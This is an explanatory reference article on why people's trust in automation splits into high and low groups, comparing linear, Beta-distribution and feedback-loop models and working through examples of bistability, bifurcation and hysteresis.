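# Why trust in automation splits into high and low: nonlinear models, the evidence, and the linear alternative

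## What does it mean to say that trust in automation is bimodal?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automated system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined it in cockpits, ships, factories and cars and, more recently, in work with AI systems. Much of this research is about how trust rises and falls with the machine's performance. A smaller literature is about why people who use the same machine can differ so much in how far they trust it.

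Trust in automation is bimodal when people's trust ratings form two peaks, one high and one low, with few ratings in between. Suppose that two operators each run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they can control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The controllers are identical and fail equally often. On the first morning, both operators use the controller occasionally. By the third day, one uses it all the time and the other never does, and they rate their trust in it at 9 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. If many operators diverged like this, the distribution of their ratings would be bimodal.

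### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

The definition of trust above comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is the act of leaving the task to the automation or following its advice. They borrow a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, two steps before behaviour, so an operator can trust the controller, intend to use it, and still run the pump by hand because there is no time to switch over or setting up the controller takes more effort than it saves.

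Reliance is easier to observe than trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) defines reliance at any moment as the time the automation has been on divided by the total time elapsed. An operator who has the controller on from minute 0 to 10 and again from minute 20 to 30 has a reliance of 20/40, or 0.5, at minute 40. An operator who used it for the first twenty minutes and then gave up on it for good has the same reliance, so a value near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the operator habitually uses the automation about half the time. The review also finds that trust ratings and use generally go together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

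Reliance depends on self-confidence, the person's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand, as well as on trust. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, treat reliance as a repeated choice between automatic and manual control, so how the person sees each option matters. Lee and See describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be wrong. In another study they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

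### Why both extremes are costly

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. The two pump controllers in the example are identical, so trust ratings of 9 and 2 cannot both be calibrated. Opposite habits of use are a warning sign, but they do not prove that either operator is wrong, because a very skilled operator may be right to run by hand a pump that a novice should leave to the controller.

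The standard terms for the two ways people misjudge how much to use automation, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions, and disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

Misuse has led to the more dramatic accidents. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, then ran aground. Workload also contributes to such accidents, along with high trust. In the experiments Lee and See review, people who monitored a highly reliable system alongside other tasks tended to miss its failures, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them.

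Disuse rarely makes the news, but it wastes whatever the automation could have contributed. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, especially to designers who forget how rare the alarming condition is. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It will produce about ten false alarms for each real fault, so an operator who learns to ignore it will usually be right but will also ignore the real faults.

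A population that splits into high and low trust could therefore suffer from both problems at once. An average would hide this. If half the operators rate a machine at 9 and half at 2, the mean is 5.5, which might match the machine's capability quite well even though every operator's rating is far from it.

### Three findings that go by similar names

Writers on trust use words like "extreme", "polarised" and "bimodal" for at least three different observations, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

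**All-or-none use by one person.** Lee and See report that the interplay of trust and reliance can lead people to adopt either fully automatic or fully manual control. This is a claim about behaviour, and it does not require extreme trust. Imagine an operator whose trust is 6 and whose self-confidence is 5, and who simply picks whichever option looks better. That operator will use the controller every time. A colleague with the numbers the other way round will never use it. Their trust differs by a single point on a ten-point scale, yet their reliance differs by 100 percentage points. (Lee and See also caution that on/off is a simplification: real automation often has many modes, and people use it by degrees.)

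Trust in automation is bimodal across people when their ratings form two peaks, one high and one low, with a dip between them. Finding a high group and a low group is not enough, because an analyst can get both by cutting any set of ratings at the median, even one with a single peak in the middle. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, asserts that a bimodal pattern appears when highly reliable but imperfect automation fails, and that predisposition to trust explains the pattern poorly. The committee cites no study for this, so the claim is hard to weigh. *Bimodal Trust* (Kamaraj and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to drivers' high and low trust in vehicle automation.

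Trust can be bimodal across teams, with some whole teams ending high and others low. Individual ratings alone can't show this, because it depends on how people are grouped. If four people rate a system at 9 and another four rate it at 2, dividing them into teams by rating gives team averages of 9 and 2. If each team instead has two people from each group, both averages are 5.5, although the eight ratings are the same. A split between teams requires that members of a team agree with each other and disagree with the other team. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, built a simulation in which trust can diverge both within teams and between them. These are different outcomes even if one mechanism produces both.

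### Two peaks without two stable levels

"Bimodal" describes a set of measurements, while "bistable" describes a process that has two stable levels under the same conditions, so that the starting point or a shock determines which level it reaches. Bimodal measurements can come from a process that isn't bistable, and a bistable process doesn't always produce bimodal measurements.

A simple linear process can produce a bimodal distribution of trust if people differ to begin with. In a hypothetical group of fifty sceptics and fifty enthusiasts, each person's trust drifts towards a personal level, 3 for sceptics and 8 for enthusiasts, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each day. After a few weeks the group's ratings have two sharp peaks, but each person still has only one stable level. If an impressive demonstration lifts a sceptic's trust to 9, it then falls back towards 3, reaching 7.8 after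 one day, 6.8 after two, 6.1 after three and about 3.6 after ten.

(Real ratings scatter, and with enough scatter even this mixture shows only one peak. For two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, the two peaks appear only if the group averages lie more than two standard deviations apart.)

Now take a hundred people who are all alike, and let the daily change in trust *T* be

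change = −*c* × (*T* − 3) × (*T* − 5) × (*T* − 8),

where *c* is a small positive number. No one has proposed this as a model of trust; it is merely a short formula with the right shape. The change is zero at 3, 5 and 8. Between 5 and 8 it is positive, so trust climbs towards 8, and between 3 and 5 it is negative, so trust sinks towards 3. Someone who starts at 4.8 ends as a sceptic and someone who starts at 5.2 ends as an enthusiast, though they are the same kind of person facing the same machine. And a demonstration that lifts a settled sceptic from 3 to 6 works for good, because from 6 trust carries on up to 8 by itself.

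If everyone in this second group starts above 5, they all finish near 8 and the ratings have a single peak. So a bistable process can produce a distribution with one peak, just as a linear process can produce a split.

### A ball in a landscape

The standard picture of this is a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position from left to right represents a person's trust, and the ground slopes down in the direction trust tends to move. The ball has no momentum, so it stops wherever the ground is level. Each of these points is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if the ball returns after a small push, as at the bottom of a valley, and unstable if a small push sends it away, as at the top of a ridge.

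A person's trust is like a ball that settles at the bottom of a valley. In the first group, sceptics and enthusiasts have different landscapes, each with a single valley, at 3 for the sceptics and at 8 for the enthusiasts. In the second group, everyone has the same landscape, with valleys at 3 and 8 and a ridge at 5. People settle in different valleys because they started on different sides of the ridge or because an early shock carried them across it. Ordinary experience also moves the ball a little every day. This hardly matters in a deep valley, but if the ridge is low, an unlucky week may be enough to push the ball over it.

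The landscape can also change shape with conditions such as the automation's reliability. As reliability falls, the upper valley might grow shallower until it merges with the ridge and disappears, and a ball resting there would roll down to the lower valley. Such a change in the number or stability of the equilibria is called a bifurcation. Close to a bifurcation, a slight loss of reliability causes trust to collapse, whereas the same loss further away would have lowered it only slightly. Repairing the machine may then restore the upper valley without returning the ball to it. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis, and Lee and See suggest it as a kind of miscalibration that static accounts of trust would miss.

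### Where does the split come from?

Researchers disagree about which of these pictures, if either, fits the people in the experiments. Lee and See lean towards an explanation based on the dynamics of trust. People who distrust a machine don't use it, so they have little chance to regain trust in it. In this account, a small difference in predisposition may determine whether someone first switches the automation on, and experience then widens the gap. Renata and Lee similarly distinguish convergent behaviour, which reaches similar endpoints, from contingent behaviour, in which small disturbances lead to different endpoints.

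The rival explanation is that people have lasting differences that the machine does not create. Parasuraman and Riley found individual differences in automation use large enough to make prediction difficult. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes some participants whose trust stayed low even after the automation had been highly reliable, and others whose trust started high and remained there. This pattern fits a nonlinear model with two stable states of trust, but it fits a mixture of sceptics and enthusiasts equally well.

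The National Academies' remark that predisposition accounts for the split poorly is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because a questionnaire on predisposition captures one trait, and possibly not the one that matters. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for low scorers, which is the reverse of what the scale's name would suggest. People also differ in manual skill, in past experience with similar machines and in how well they understand the one they are using, and a weak correlation with one questionnaire doesn't rule out any of these differences as an explanation.

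The split may also come partly from how researchers measure trust. In the crudest case, a yes-or-no question produces two values however people's attitudes are distributed. The timing of the measurement matters more. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most studies have measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, and two people with the same trust at that moment may be changing in different ways. Trust also typically drops after a failure and then recovers gradually, so a single measurement during the recovery could find fast recoverers near the top of the scale and slow ones still near the bottom. Those two peaks would reflect real but temporary differences in trust.

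A widely used questionnaire treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one continuum, but the National Academies committee suspects that they are separate things. It hypothesizes that actively suspecting a teammate and looking for reasons to trust it are different states of mind, and that people may switch between them. An operator who thinks the controller is mediocre and one who thinks someone has hacked it could both rate their trust as 2. If the committee is right, the lower peak contains at least two kinds of people, and only some of them would trust the machine more after watching it perform well.

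## How do the simpler models explain trust, and what do they predict?

The simpler models treat trust as a kind of running average of experience. Good performance raises it, failures lower it, and the effect of older events fades. If conditions hold steady, each person's trust approaches a single level, wherever it started. A lasting split therefore requires lasting differences between the people or between their machines, as with the sceptics and enthusiasts in the earlier example.

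### The juice plant

The oldest of these models comes from experiments with a simulated orange juice plant. In the early 1990s, John Lee (who later wrote the 2004 review with See) and Neville Moray asked people to pasteurise juice with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. In the first experiment, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed ten training trials and fifty experimental trials over three days, rating their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

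Lee and Moray began with an ordinary regression, in which trust depended on the current fault and on the plant's current performance (its output divided by its input). That regression had no memory, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out, so Lee and Moray (1992) added the previous trial's trust, fault and performance. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted equation. With the products multiplied out, it is

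*T*(*n*) = 0.570 *T*(*n*−1) − 0.740 *F*(*n*) + 0.296 *F*(*n*−1) + 0.062 *P*(*n*) − 0.013 *P*(*n*−1)

Here *T*(*n*) is trust after trial *n*, *P* is performance as a percentage of the best possible, and *F* is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (the pump strays from its setting by 15%) to 4 (35%).

Suppose a pump has the largest fault on a single trial while performance stays the same. Trust drops by 0.740 × 4, or 2.96 points, on that trial. It is 0.50 points below its original level on the next trial, then 0.29, then 0.16. If the fault also lowers performance by 20 points on that trial, trust drops by 4.2 points and is still 0.95 points down one trial later. If a fault of the same size is permanent and performance again stays the same, trust is 2.96 points below its original level on the first trial, then 3.46, then 3.75, and eventually about 4.1. It stays there until someone repairs the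 pump, then climbs back to its original level.

The equation includes only one past trial because Lee and Moray found, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, that adding the trials two or three back fitted the ratings no better. Older trials still affect the prediction, since past trust already reflects them. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) found that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

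A second equation, from 1994, predicts how much the operator uses the automation. The share of automatic control on one trial is a weighted sum of the share on the previous trial, the difference between trust and self-confidence, a constant for each person, and noise. According to Lee, a time-series model of this kind explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used each of the three controllers. Those figures are for use and don't measure the accuracy of the trust equation. They are also less impressive than they look, because the model includes what someone did on the last trial, which already helps predict what they will do on the next.

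The personal constant is more relevant to bimodal trust. Lee called it an individual bias, and in a later experiment it corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. So even in the original juice plant, the model had to include lasting differences between people to fit their behaviour. It had no term for the effect of use on trust.

Raeth and Reising modeled how much fighter pilots would trust their decision aids. They replaced the single previous trial with a weighted average over many past moments, and they capped the recovery of trust according to how dangerous the mission was. In their simulated missions, trust fell with each failure and then recovered. After seven failures, the "experienced" pilot took longer to return to 90% trust than the "inexperienced" one, whose model gave more weight to recent events. No pilots took part, and Lee objected that the original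 coefficients came from six-minute trials, while the simulation applied them every twelve seconds. Raeth and Reising also doubted their result that pilots would still have more than 10% trust after seven failures, because a real pilot might lose all trust and regain it slowly or never, which their model could not represent.

Later models have replaced the juice plant equation, partly because it is so specific to that plant. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that it needs measures of fault and performance that other tasks may not have, and that it does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of them.

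### Why the first-order model has one endpoint

Most of the behaviour of the juice plant equation survives in a much shorter one:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) *T*(*n*−1) + *s* · *x*

Here *x* is the current input, such as the person's belief about what the automation can do, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast trust responds. At *s* = 0 trust never changes, and at *s* = 1 it equals the latest input. Gao and Lee use this equation, plus noise, for the trust part of their model. A 2017 study by Yang and colleagues also found that a first-order linear system described the trust of an average participant.

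To see where trust ends up when *x* is constant, subtract *x* from both sides:

*T*(*n*) − *x* = (1 − *s*) × (*T*(*n*−1) − *x*)

The left side is the current gap between trust and *x*, and the bracket on the right is the same gap one step earlier. Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − *s*, so after *n* steps it is (1 − *s*)ⁿ times its original size. The gap therefore approaches zero wherever trust starts.

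With *s* = 0.5 and *x* = 7, a sceptic whose trust starts at 1 moves to 4, 5.5, 6.25 and 6.63, while an enthusiast who starts at 10 moves to 8.5, 7.75, 7.38 and 7.19. The gap between them shrinks from nine points to about half a point in four steps. A shock fades in the same way. If a failure lowers someone's trust from 7 to 3, the four-point loss shrinks to two points, then one, then a half.

A smaller *s* slows this change but doesn't affect the final level of trust. Two people with different values of *s* may have very different levels of trust on the second day of an experiment, but given the same constant input they will end at the same level. The effects of first impressions and bad luck therefore wear off.

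If the input varies around 7 with bell-shaped noise, trust also scatters around 7 in a single peak, and with *s* = 0.5 its standard deviation is 58% of the noise's. Trust can form two peaks, however, when each input is either a success (10) or a failure (0) and *s* is close to 1. At *s* = 0.9, everyone whose last trial succeeded has a trust of at least 9 and everyone whose last trial failed has a trust of at most 1, so a snapshot of the group would be bimodal. But people would keep switching between the peaks, which trial-by-trial ratings would reveal.

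### Linear models with lasting differences

A model by Akash and colleagues, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, includes a fixed expectation that differs from person to person. At each step, trust moves partly towards the latest experience, partly towards the person's own average of past trust, and partly towards this expectation. Once trust has settled, it equals its past average, so that term drops out and trust is a weighted average of experience and expectation. If the two weights are equal and the machine provides an experience worth 8, someone who expected 2 settles at 5 and someone who expected 10 settles at 9. The difference between them lasts, although each person has only one stable level of trust.

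In Xu and Dudek's model, Optimo, people's trust can diverge even further. Optimo infers a supervisor's trust in a robot from the robot's performance and the supervisor's interventions. In the version that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give, the expected new trust is the old trust plus a constant, a weighted term for current performance, and a weighted term for the change in performance. No term returns trust to a middle value, so under steady performance it moves by the same amount at each step until it reaches an end of the scale.

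In an invented example, two supervisors watch the same robot perform at 0.8, and both give performance a weight of 0.1. One has a constant of −0.07, so trust rises by 0.01 per step, while the other has a constant of −0.09, so trust falls by the same amount. If both start at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, one reaches the top and the other the bottom after fifty steps. A small permanent difference between people can therefore send them to opposite extremes, even if trust has no effect on how much they use the robot. Each supervisor's trust still has only one end point, wherever it starts. If the second supervisor's trust were raised to 0.9, it would still fall to zero, but later.

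### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, start from the idea that a reasonable person keeps something like a tally. Their model has two running counts, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Each success adds a weight *w*ˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight *w*ᶠ to β. Trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, and the predicted trust is its mean:

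trust = α / (α + β)

The four numbers that describe a person are the two starting counts and the two weights. Large starting counts mean a firm prior opinion, and their ratio determines whether it is favourable.

Suppose that the machine succeeds 80% of the time and that a person gives successes a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 30. Over *n* trials there will be about 0.8*n* successes, which add 16*n* to α, and 0.2*n* failures, which add 6*n* to β. As *n* grows, these swamp the starting counts, and trust approaches 16/(16 + 6), or about 0.73. For reliability *r* the general formula is

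endpoint = *r* *w*ˢ / (*r* *w*ˢ + (1 − *r*) *w*ᶠ)

The starting counts don't appear in it. An enthusiast with counts of 90 and 10 starts with trust of 0.90, and a sceptic with counts of 10 and 90 starts with trust of 0.10. After ten trials with eight successes, their trust is 0.78 and 0.53, and after a hundred trials with eighty successes, it is 0.73 and 0.70.

This isn't strictly a linear model, but it is a close relative of one. Write *D* for the sum of the two counts and *w* for the weight of whatever has just happened. A little algebra turns the update into the first-order equation again, with *x* equal to 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and with

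*s* = *w* / (*D* + *w*)

The difference is that *s* now depends on the outcome and shrinks with experience. For the enthusiast above, a failure lowers trust by 0.21 on the first trial but by about 0.01 after a hundred trials.

Guo and Yang credit this shrinking response for much of the model's accuracy and say it captures the nonlinearity of trust. "Nonlinearity" is a fair description, but it can mislead anyone looking for two stable levels, because a nonlinear process can still have a single endpoint, as this one does.

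In the Beta model, trust changes most when it is far from its endpoint. For someone with the same weights (20 for a success and 30 for a failure) and counts that add up to 500, a success at a trust of 0.90 adds 0.004 and a failure removes 0.051. At a trust of 0.20, a success adds 0.031 and a failure removes 0.011. So good performance raises trust most in distrustful people, as long as they see it.

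People's levels of trust can still end up far apart if they weight successes or failures differently. With the same machine and the same success weight of 20, someone who gives failures a weight of 200 instead of 30 will settle at a trust level of 0.29. The distribution of trust in a workforce containing both types would have two peaks, and further experience with that machine would not merge them.

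*Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025) adds forgetting and drift to a Beta model of trust in automated vehicles, so that trust can also respond to uncertainty and changing conditions. If forgetting removes the same fraction of both counts at every step, the total stops growing, *s* stops shrinking, and the model behaves much like the first-order equation. An experienced user's trust then keeps reacting to failures, but it still fluctuates around one level. Wen and Mounir have applied their model only to simulated driving scenarios, which can't show whether drivers behave that way.

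### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

Yang's group at the University of Michigan designed the Beta model around three regularities. Continuity means trust changes little from one moment to the next. Negativity bias means a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Stabilisation means trust settles as a person gains experience with the same machine.

The newest evidence for all three comes from pharmacists doing a task close to their real job. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. An AI system helped them either from the start or only when its answer differed from their first one. The pharmacists did 100 trials in each of these conditions, learned after each trial whether the AI had been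 right, and then rated their trust in it from 0 to 100.

Successive ratings were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened as the ratings were further apart in time, as continuity requires. Correct predictions changed trust by 2.98 points on average and wrong ones by 15.80. The changes became smaller with practice. The effect of a wrong prediction shrank by 0.40 points with each additional error, or about eight points over the 21 errors in a block.

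Kim and colleagues chose images that lowered the AI's accuracy from its normal 98.5% to about 79%, because otherwise the pharmacists would have seen too few mistakes. Each mistake might be more of a shock when a system almost never makes one.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found the same imbalance among 75 people in a memory task, where a decision aid recommended which of two pictures they had seen before. Wrong recommendations lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on whether the person's own answers were right, and correct recommendations raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

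Trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success partly because high trust has more room to fall than to rise, so the imbalance alone doesn't show that people give failures several times the weight of successes. Someone whose trust is 80 out of 100 can rise by 20 points and fall by 80. In the first-order equation, with inputs of 100 for success and 0 for failure, that person loses four times as much trust from a failure as they gain from a success, even though *s* is the same for both. The pharmacists' ratio was about five to one. Guo and Yang, whose model accounts for the limits of the scale, still found larger weights for failures than for successes in most participants, which is better evidence of a real bias.

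None of the three regularities is evidence for one stable level over two. Trust in a bistable process is also continuous from moment to moment and settles down, though not always at the same level. Negativity bias could make a split more likely by driving people out of the higher stable level, or it could lower everyone's single endpoint.

### How well does the Beta model predict?

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first estimated typical starting counts and weights from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these to fit the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

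The Beta model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for Optimo. The error was smaller when people gave ratings more often, at 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. The Beta model's predictions also stay between 0 and 1 because they are shares of a total. The juice plant equation can go off its scale, and the version that Raeth and Reising give settles at 11.4 out of 10 with perfect performance and no faults.

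The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the older models. Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' record of successes and failures, although Optimo normally also learns from what the person does. Their model also did not fit every participant, since a few reported hardly any trust throughout.

The comparison included no model with two stable levels of trust, so such a model might have done as well as the Beta model, better or worse. The Beta model and its rivals all predict that each person's trust settles at a single level. The Beta model's accuracy shows that a personal tally with diminishing updates describes most people's ratings over about an hour.

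The average ratings at the end of the memory experiment are no more decisive. They were 57, 74 and 82 out of 100 for people whose aid was 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. The endpoint formula with weights of 20 and 30 gives 61, 73 and 86, which is close, considering that nobody fitted those weights to the data. But the standard deviation was 26 points in the least reliable condition, compared with 15 in the most reliable one. An average of 57 with that much spread could come from a single group with widely varying ratings or from two separate groups.

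The Beta model has only one endpoint partly because it assumes that the person learns the result of every task immediately. The pharmacists did, whether or not they took the AI's advice. But an operator who has switched off an automatic pump may learn nothing about how it would have performed. Both counts in the model would then stop growing, and trust would stay at the level it reached after the pump last performed badly.

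## How can trust and use feed each other until trust has two stable levels?

Lee and See explain all-or-none use with a loop in which trust affects how much people use the automation, and use affects what they learn about it. Trust can stay low because an operator who has switched off the pump cannot see it work well.

### The closed loop

On the high side, operators who trust the controller use it, see it succeed and come to trust it more. They also watch it less closely, and Lee and See think this may let trust keep growing even if the controller has occasional faults. Suppose it fails on one trial in four and a trusting operator notices only half of the failures. The controller then seems to that operator to work 87.5% of the time, though it actually works 75% of the time.

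*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds a similar asymmetry into a simulation of people who use an AI assistant. The simulated users learn an answer's true quality only if they check it, and unchecked answers tend to look better than they are. Trust in a poor assistant ended at 0.497 when users observed its quality by checking and at 0.534 when they didn't. The difference is small, and its direction follows from the assumption about unchecked answers.

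Lee and See conclude that a slight difference in predisposition can decide which side of the loop a person starts on. This explains why a gap in trust between two people might widen, but we need a model to explain why their trust should settle at two particular levels, or why the gap shouldn't close again later.

The loop also depends on whether people can see how well the automation performs when they aren't using it. If a system highlights possible targets on a screen, operators can judge its performance even when they ignore its advice, so it is called mode-independent. An automatic pump controller is mode-dependent, because operators can see how well it performs only while it is on. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust in the juice plant's controllers did not recover fully once the controllers became more reliable.

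### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists have studied the low-trust side of this loop more generally. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, so they are biased against options that look worse at first than they really are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options, and new automation is often both.

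In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives the example of an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if those two payoffs average above zero and only once more otherwise.

Suppose the first two payoffs average +1. They add up to 2, and the next ten add nothing on average, so the expected average over all twelve is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more payoff follows, and the expected average is −2/3. Later payoffs therefore dilute a good start more than a bad one. Across all learners, the final average is −0.141 and 58.7% end below zero, even though each learner only averaged the payoffs they saw.

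The bias can arise even when people never completely avoid the option, as in Denrell's model, and even when they reason well. Ideal Bayesian learners, who correctly account for how little they have seen, are right on average, but under Denrell's assumptions most of them still underestimate the option. The bias fades as people gain experience, so it fades slowly for someone who tries the option only once a month.

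The hot stove effect sustains only mistaken low trust, because someone who overestimates an option keeps trying it and discovers the error. With a good machine, the effect would therefore produce one group with accurate high trust and another with mistaken low trust. With a bad machine, people who started with high trust would discover the faults, and everyone would end up with low trust. Mistaken high trust can last only if something else hides the faults, such as the lax monitoring in Lee and See's argument.

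### A minimal model

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. It takes the first-order equation from the previous section and lets the input depend on use:

d*T*/d*t* = *s* [*r* · *A* + (1 − *r*) · *B* − *T*]

*T* is trust, from 0 to 1, and *s* sets how fast it responds. *A* is the experience that the person gets from using the automation, and *B* is the belief that returns when they don't use it, perhaps from its reputation or from a general suspicion of machines. The share of occasions on which they use it is *r*, so the input is a weighted average of *A* and *B*. That share depends on trust:

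*r* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*T* − *c*)))

Here *c* is self-confidence. When trust equals self-confidence, the person uses the automation half the time. The number *k* sets how strongly they favour the option that seems better. If trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.1, they use the automation 60% of the time with *k* = 4 and 73% of the time with *k* = 10.

Let *A* = 0.9, *B* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, so the machine is good, the person expects little of it when they aren't using it, and they have middling confidence in themselves. Trust stops changing when it equals the input:

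*T* = 0.1 + 0.8 *r*

At *T* = 0.5 the person uses the machine half the time, which gives an input of 0.5, so 0.5 is always an equilibrium. Whether it is stable depends on *k*.

With *k* = 4, someone whose trust is 0.6 uses the machine 60% of the time and receives an input of 0.58. The input is less than 0.6, so trust falls. At a trust of 0.4 the input is 0.42, so trust rises. Everyone's trust ends at 0.5, the only equilibrium.

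With *k* = 10, a trust of 0.6 leads to 73% use and an input of 0.68, so trust rises further. A trust of 0.4 gives an input of 0.32, so trust falls further. The equilibrium at 0.5 is now unstable, and trust moves away from it toward one of two stable levels. These are near 0.12, where the person uses the machine about 2% of the time, and near 0.88, where they use it about 98% of the time.

To see what separates the two cases, follow a small rise in trust around the loop. Starting from 0.5, a rise of 0.01 increases use by *k*/4 times as much, and use is worth *A* − *B*, or 0.8. With *k* = 4 the input therefore rises by 0.008, which is not enough to sustain the rise in trust. With *k* = 10 it rises by 0.02, twice what is needed. The loop sustains itself at this point if

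*k* (*A* − *B*) > 4

With these values of *A* and *B*, that means *k* must be above 5, the bifurcation point where one valley becomes two.

A feedback loop too weak to produce two stable levels still makes differences in trust shrink more slowly. With *k* = 4, a small gap between two people's trust near 0.5 closes at a fifth of the speed it would without feedback. If *s* is 0.1 per trial, the gap takes about 35 trials to halve instead of seven. In a short experiment, these people might seem to have settled at different levels. With *k* = 10, the gap initially doubles about every seven trials, so people who start at 0.48 and 0.52 end up 0.77 apart.

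### Who has two levels?

Biswas derives the same threshold of 4 for a loop that runs through a population instead of one person's experience. Each person's unchecked use of AI makes unchecked use look more normal to their colleagues. The mathematics has the same form, and two stable levels also require the cost of relying on the machine to lie within a certain band. In the loop between trust and use, the corresponding quantity is *c* − *B*, the amount by which self-confidence exceeds the level that belief returns to without use.

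With *k* = 10 and the other values above, trust has two stable levels only if self-confidence is between about 0.39 and 0.61. For a person with a self-confidence of 0.3, the only stable level is near 0.90, so they will learn to trust the machine even after a terrible start. For a person with a self-confidence of 0.7, the only stable level is near 0.10, so a successful demonstration will have no lasting effect.

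A workforce of these two types of people would therefore split into high and low trust, although no one in it has two stable levels. The feedback loop widens a difference of 0.4 in self-confidence into a difference of 0.8 in trust. This combines the two explanations of bimodal trust, because the people differ to begin with, as in the sceptics-and-enthusiasts account, and feedback between trust and use increases the difference. Data that rule out a purely linear process would not rule out this combined explanation.

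### Losing trust and failing to regain it

Now suppose the machine deteriorates. The table shows how the equilibria change with *A* when *k* = 10 and everything else is fixed.

| Experience from use, *A* | Lower stable level | Ridge | Upper stable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.77 | 0.11 | none | none |

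A user who starts at the upper level loses trust gradually at first. A fall in *A* from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers trust by 0.14, somewhat more than the fall in performance. As *A* falls, the ridge rises until it merges with the upper level, at a trust of about 0.65, when *A* is just above 0.77. Below that value of *A*, the only equilibrium is the lower one, so a fall of 0.01 in performance across that point lowers trust by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

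The collapse may take a while to begin. With *A* at 0.77, the input is only just below trust when trust is around 0.65, so trust stays near that level before it drops. Someone watching the ratings then might think they had stabilised.

Repairing the machine doesn't reverse the collapse. With *A* back at 0.90, a person whose trust has fallen to 0.11 is far below the ridge at 0.50 and stays near 0.12. Even a perfect machine, with *A* = 1, only lowers the ridge to 0.46. The person uses it on about 2% of occasions, so its perfect performance then hardly affects the average. For the lower level to vanish, *A* would have to exceed 2.2, but it can't exceed 1. This is the strongest form of hysteresis, because a drop in capability can destroy trust that no improvement in capability can restore. *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks* describes a similar effect in cells, where sufficiently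 strong feedback can keep a biochemical switch on even after the stimulus that triggered it has fallen to zero.

A temporary fault can lower trust permanently if it lasts long enough. Suppose *s* is 0.1 per day and *A* falls from 0.9 to 0.7 until someone repairs the machine. Trust takes about 45 days to fall from 0.88 to the ridge at 0.50. Trust therefore recovers fully if the repair comes on day 40, but keeps falling if it comes on day 50. In a linear model, trust would recover in both cases, only later in the second.

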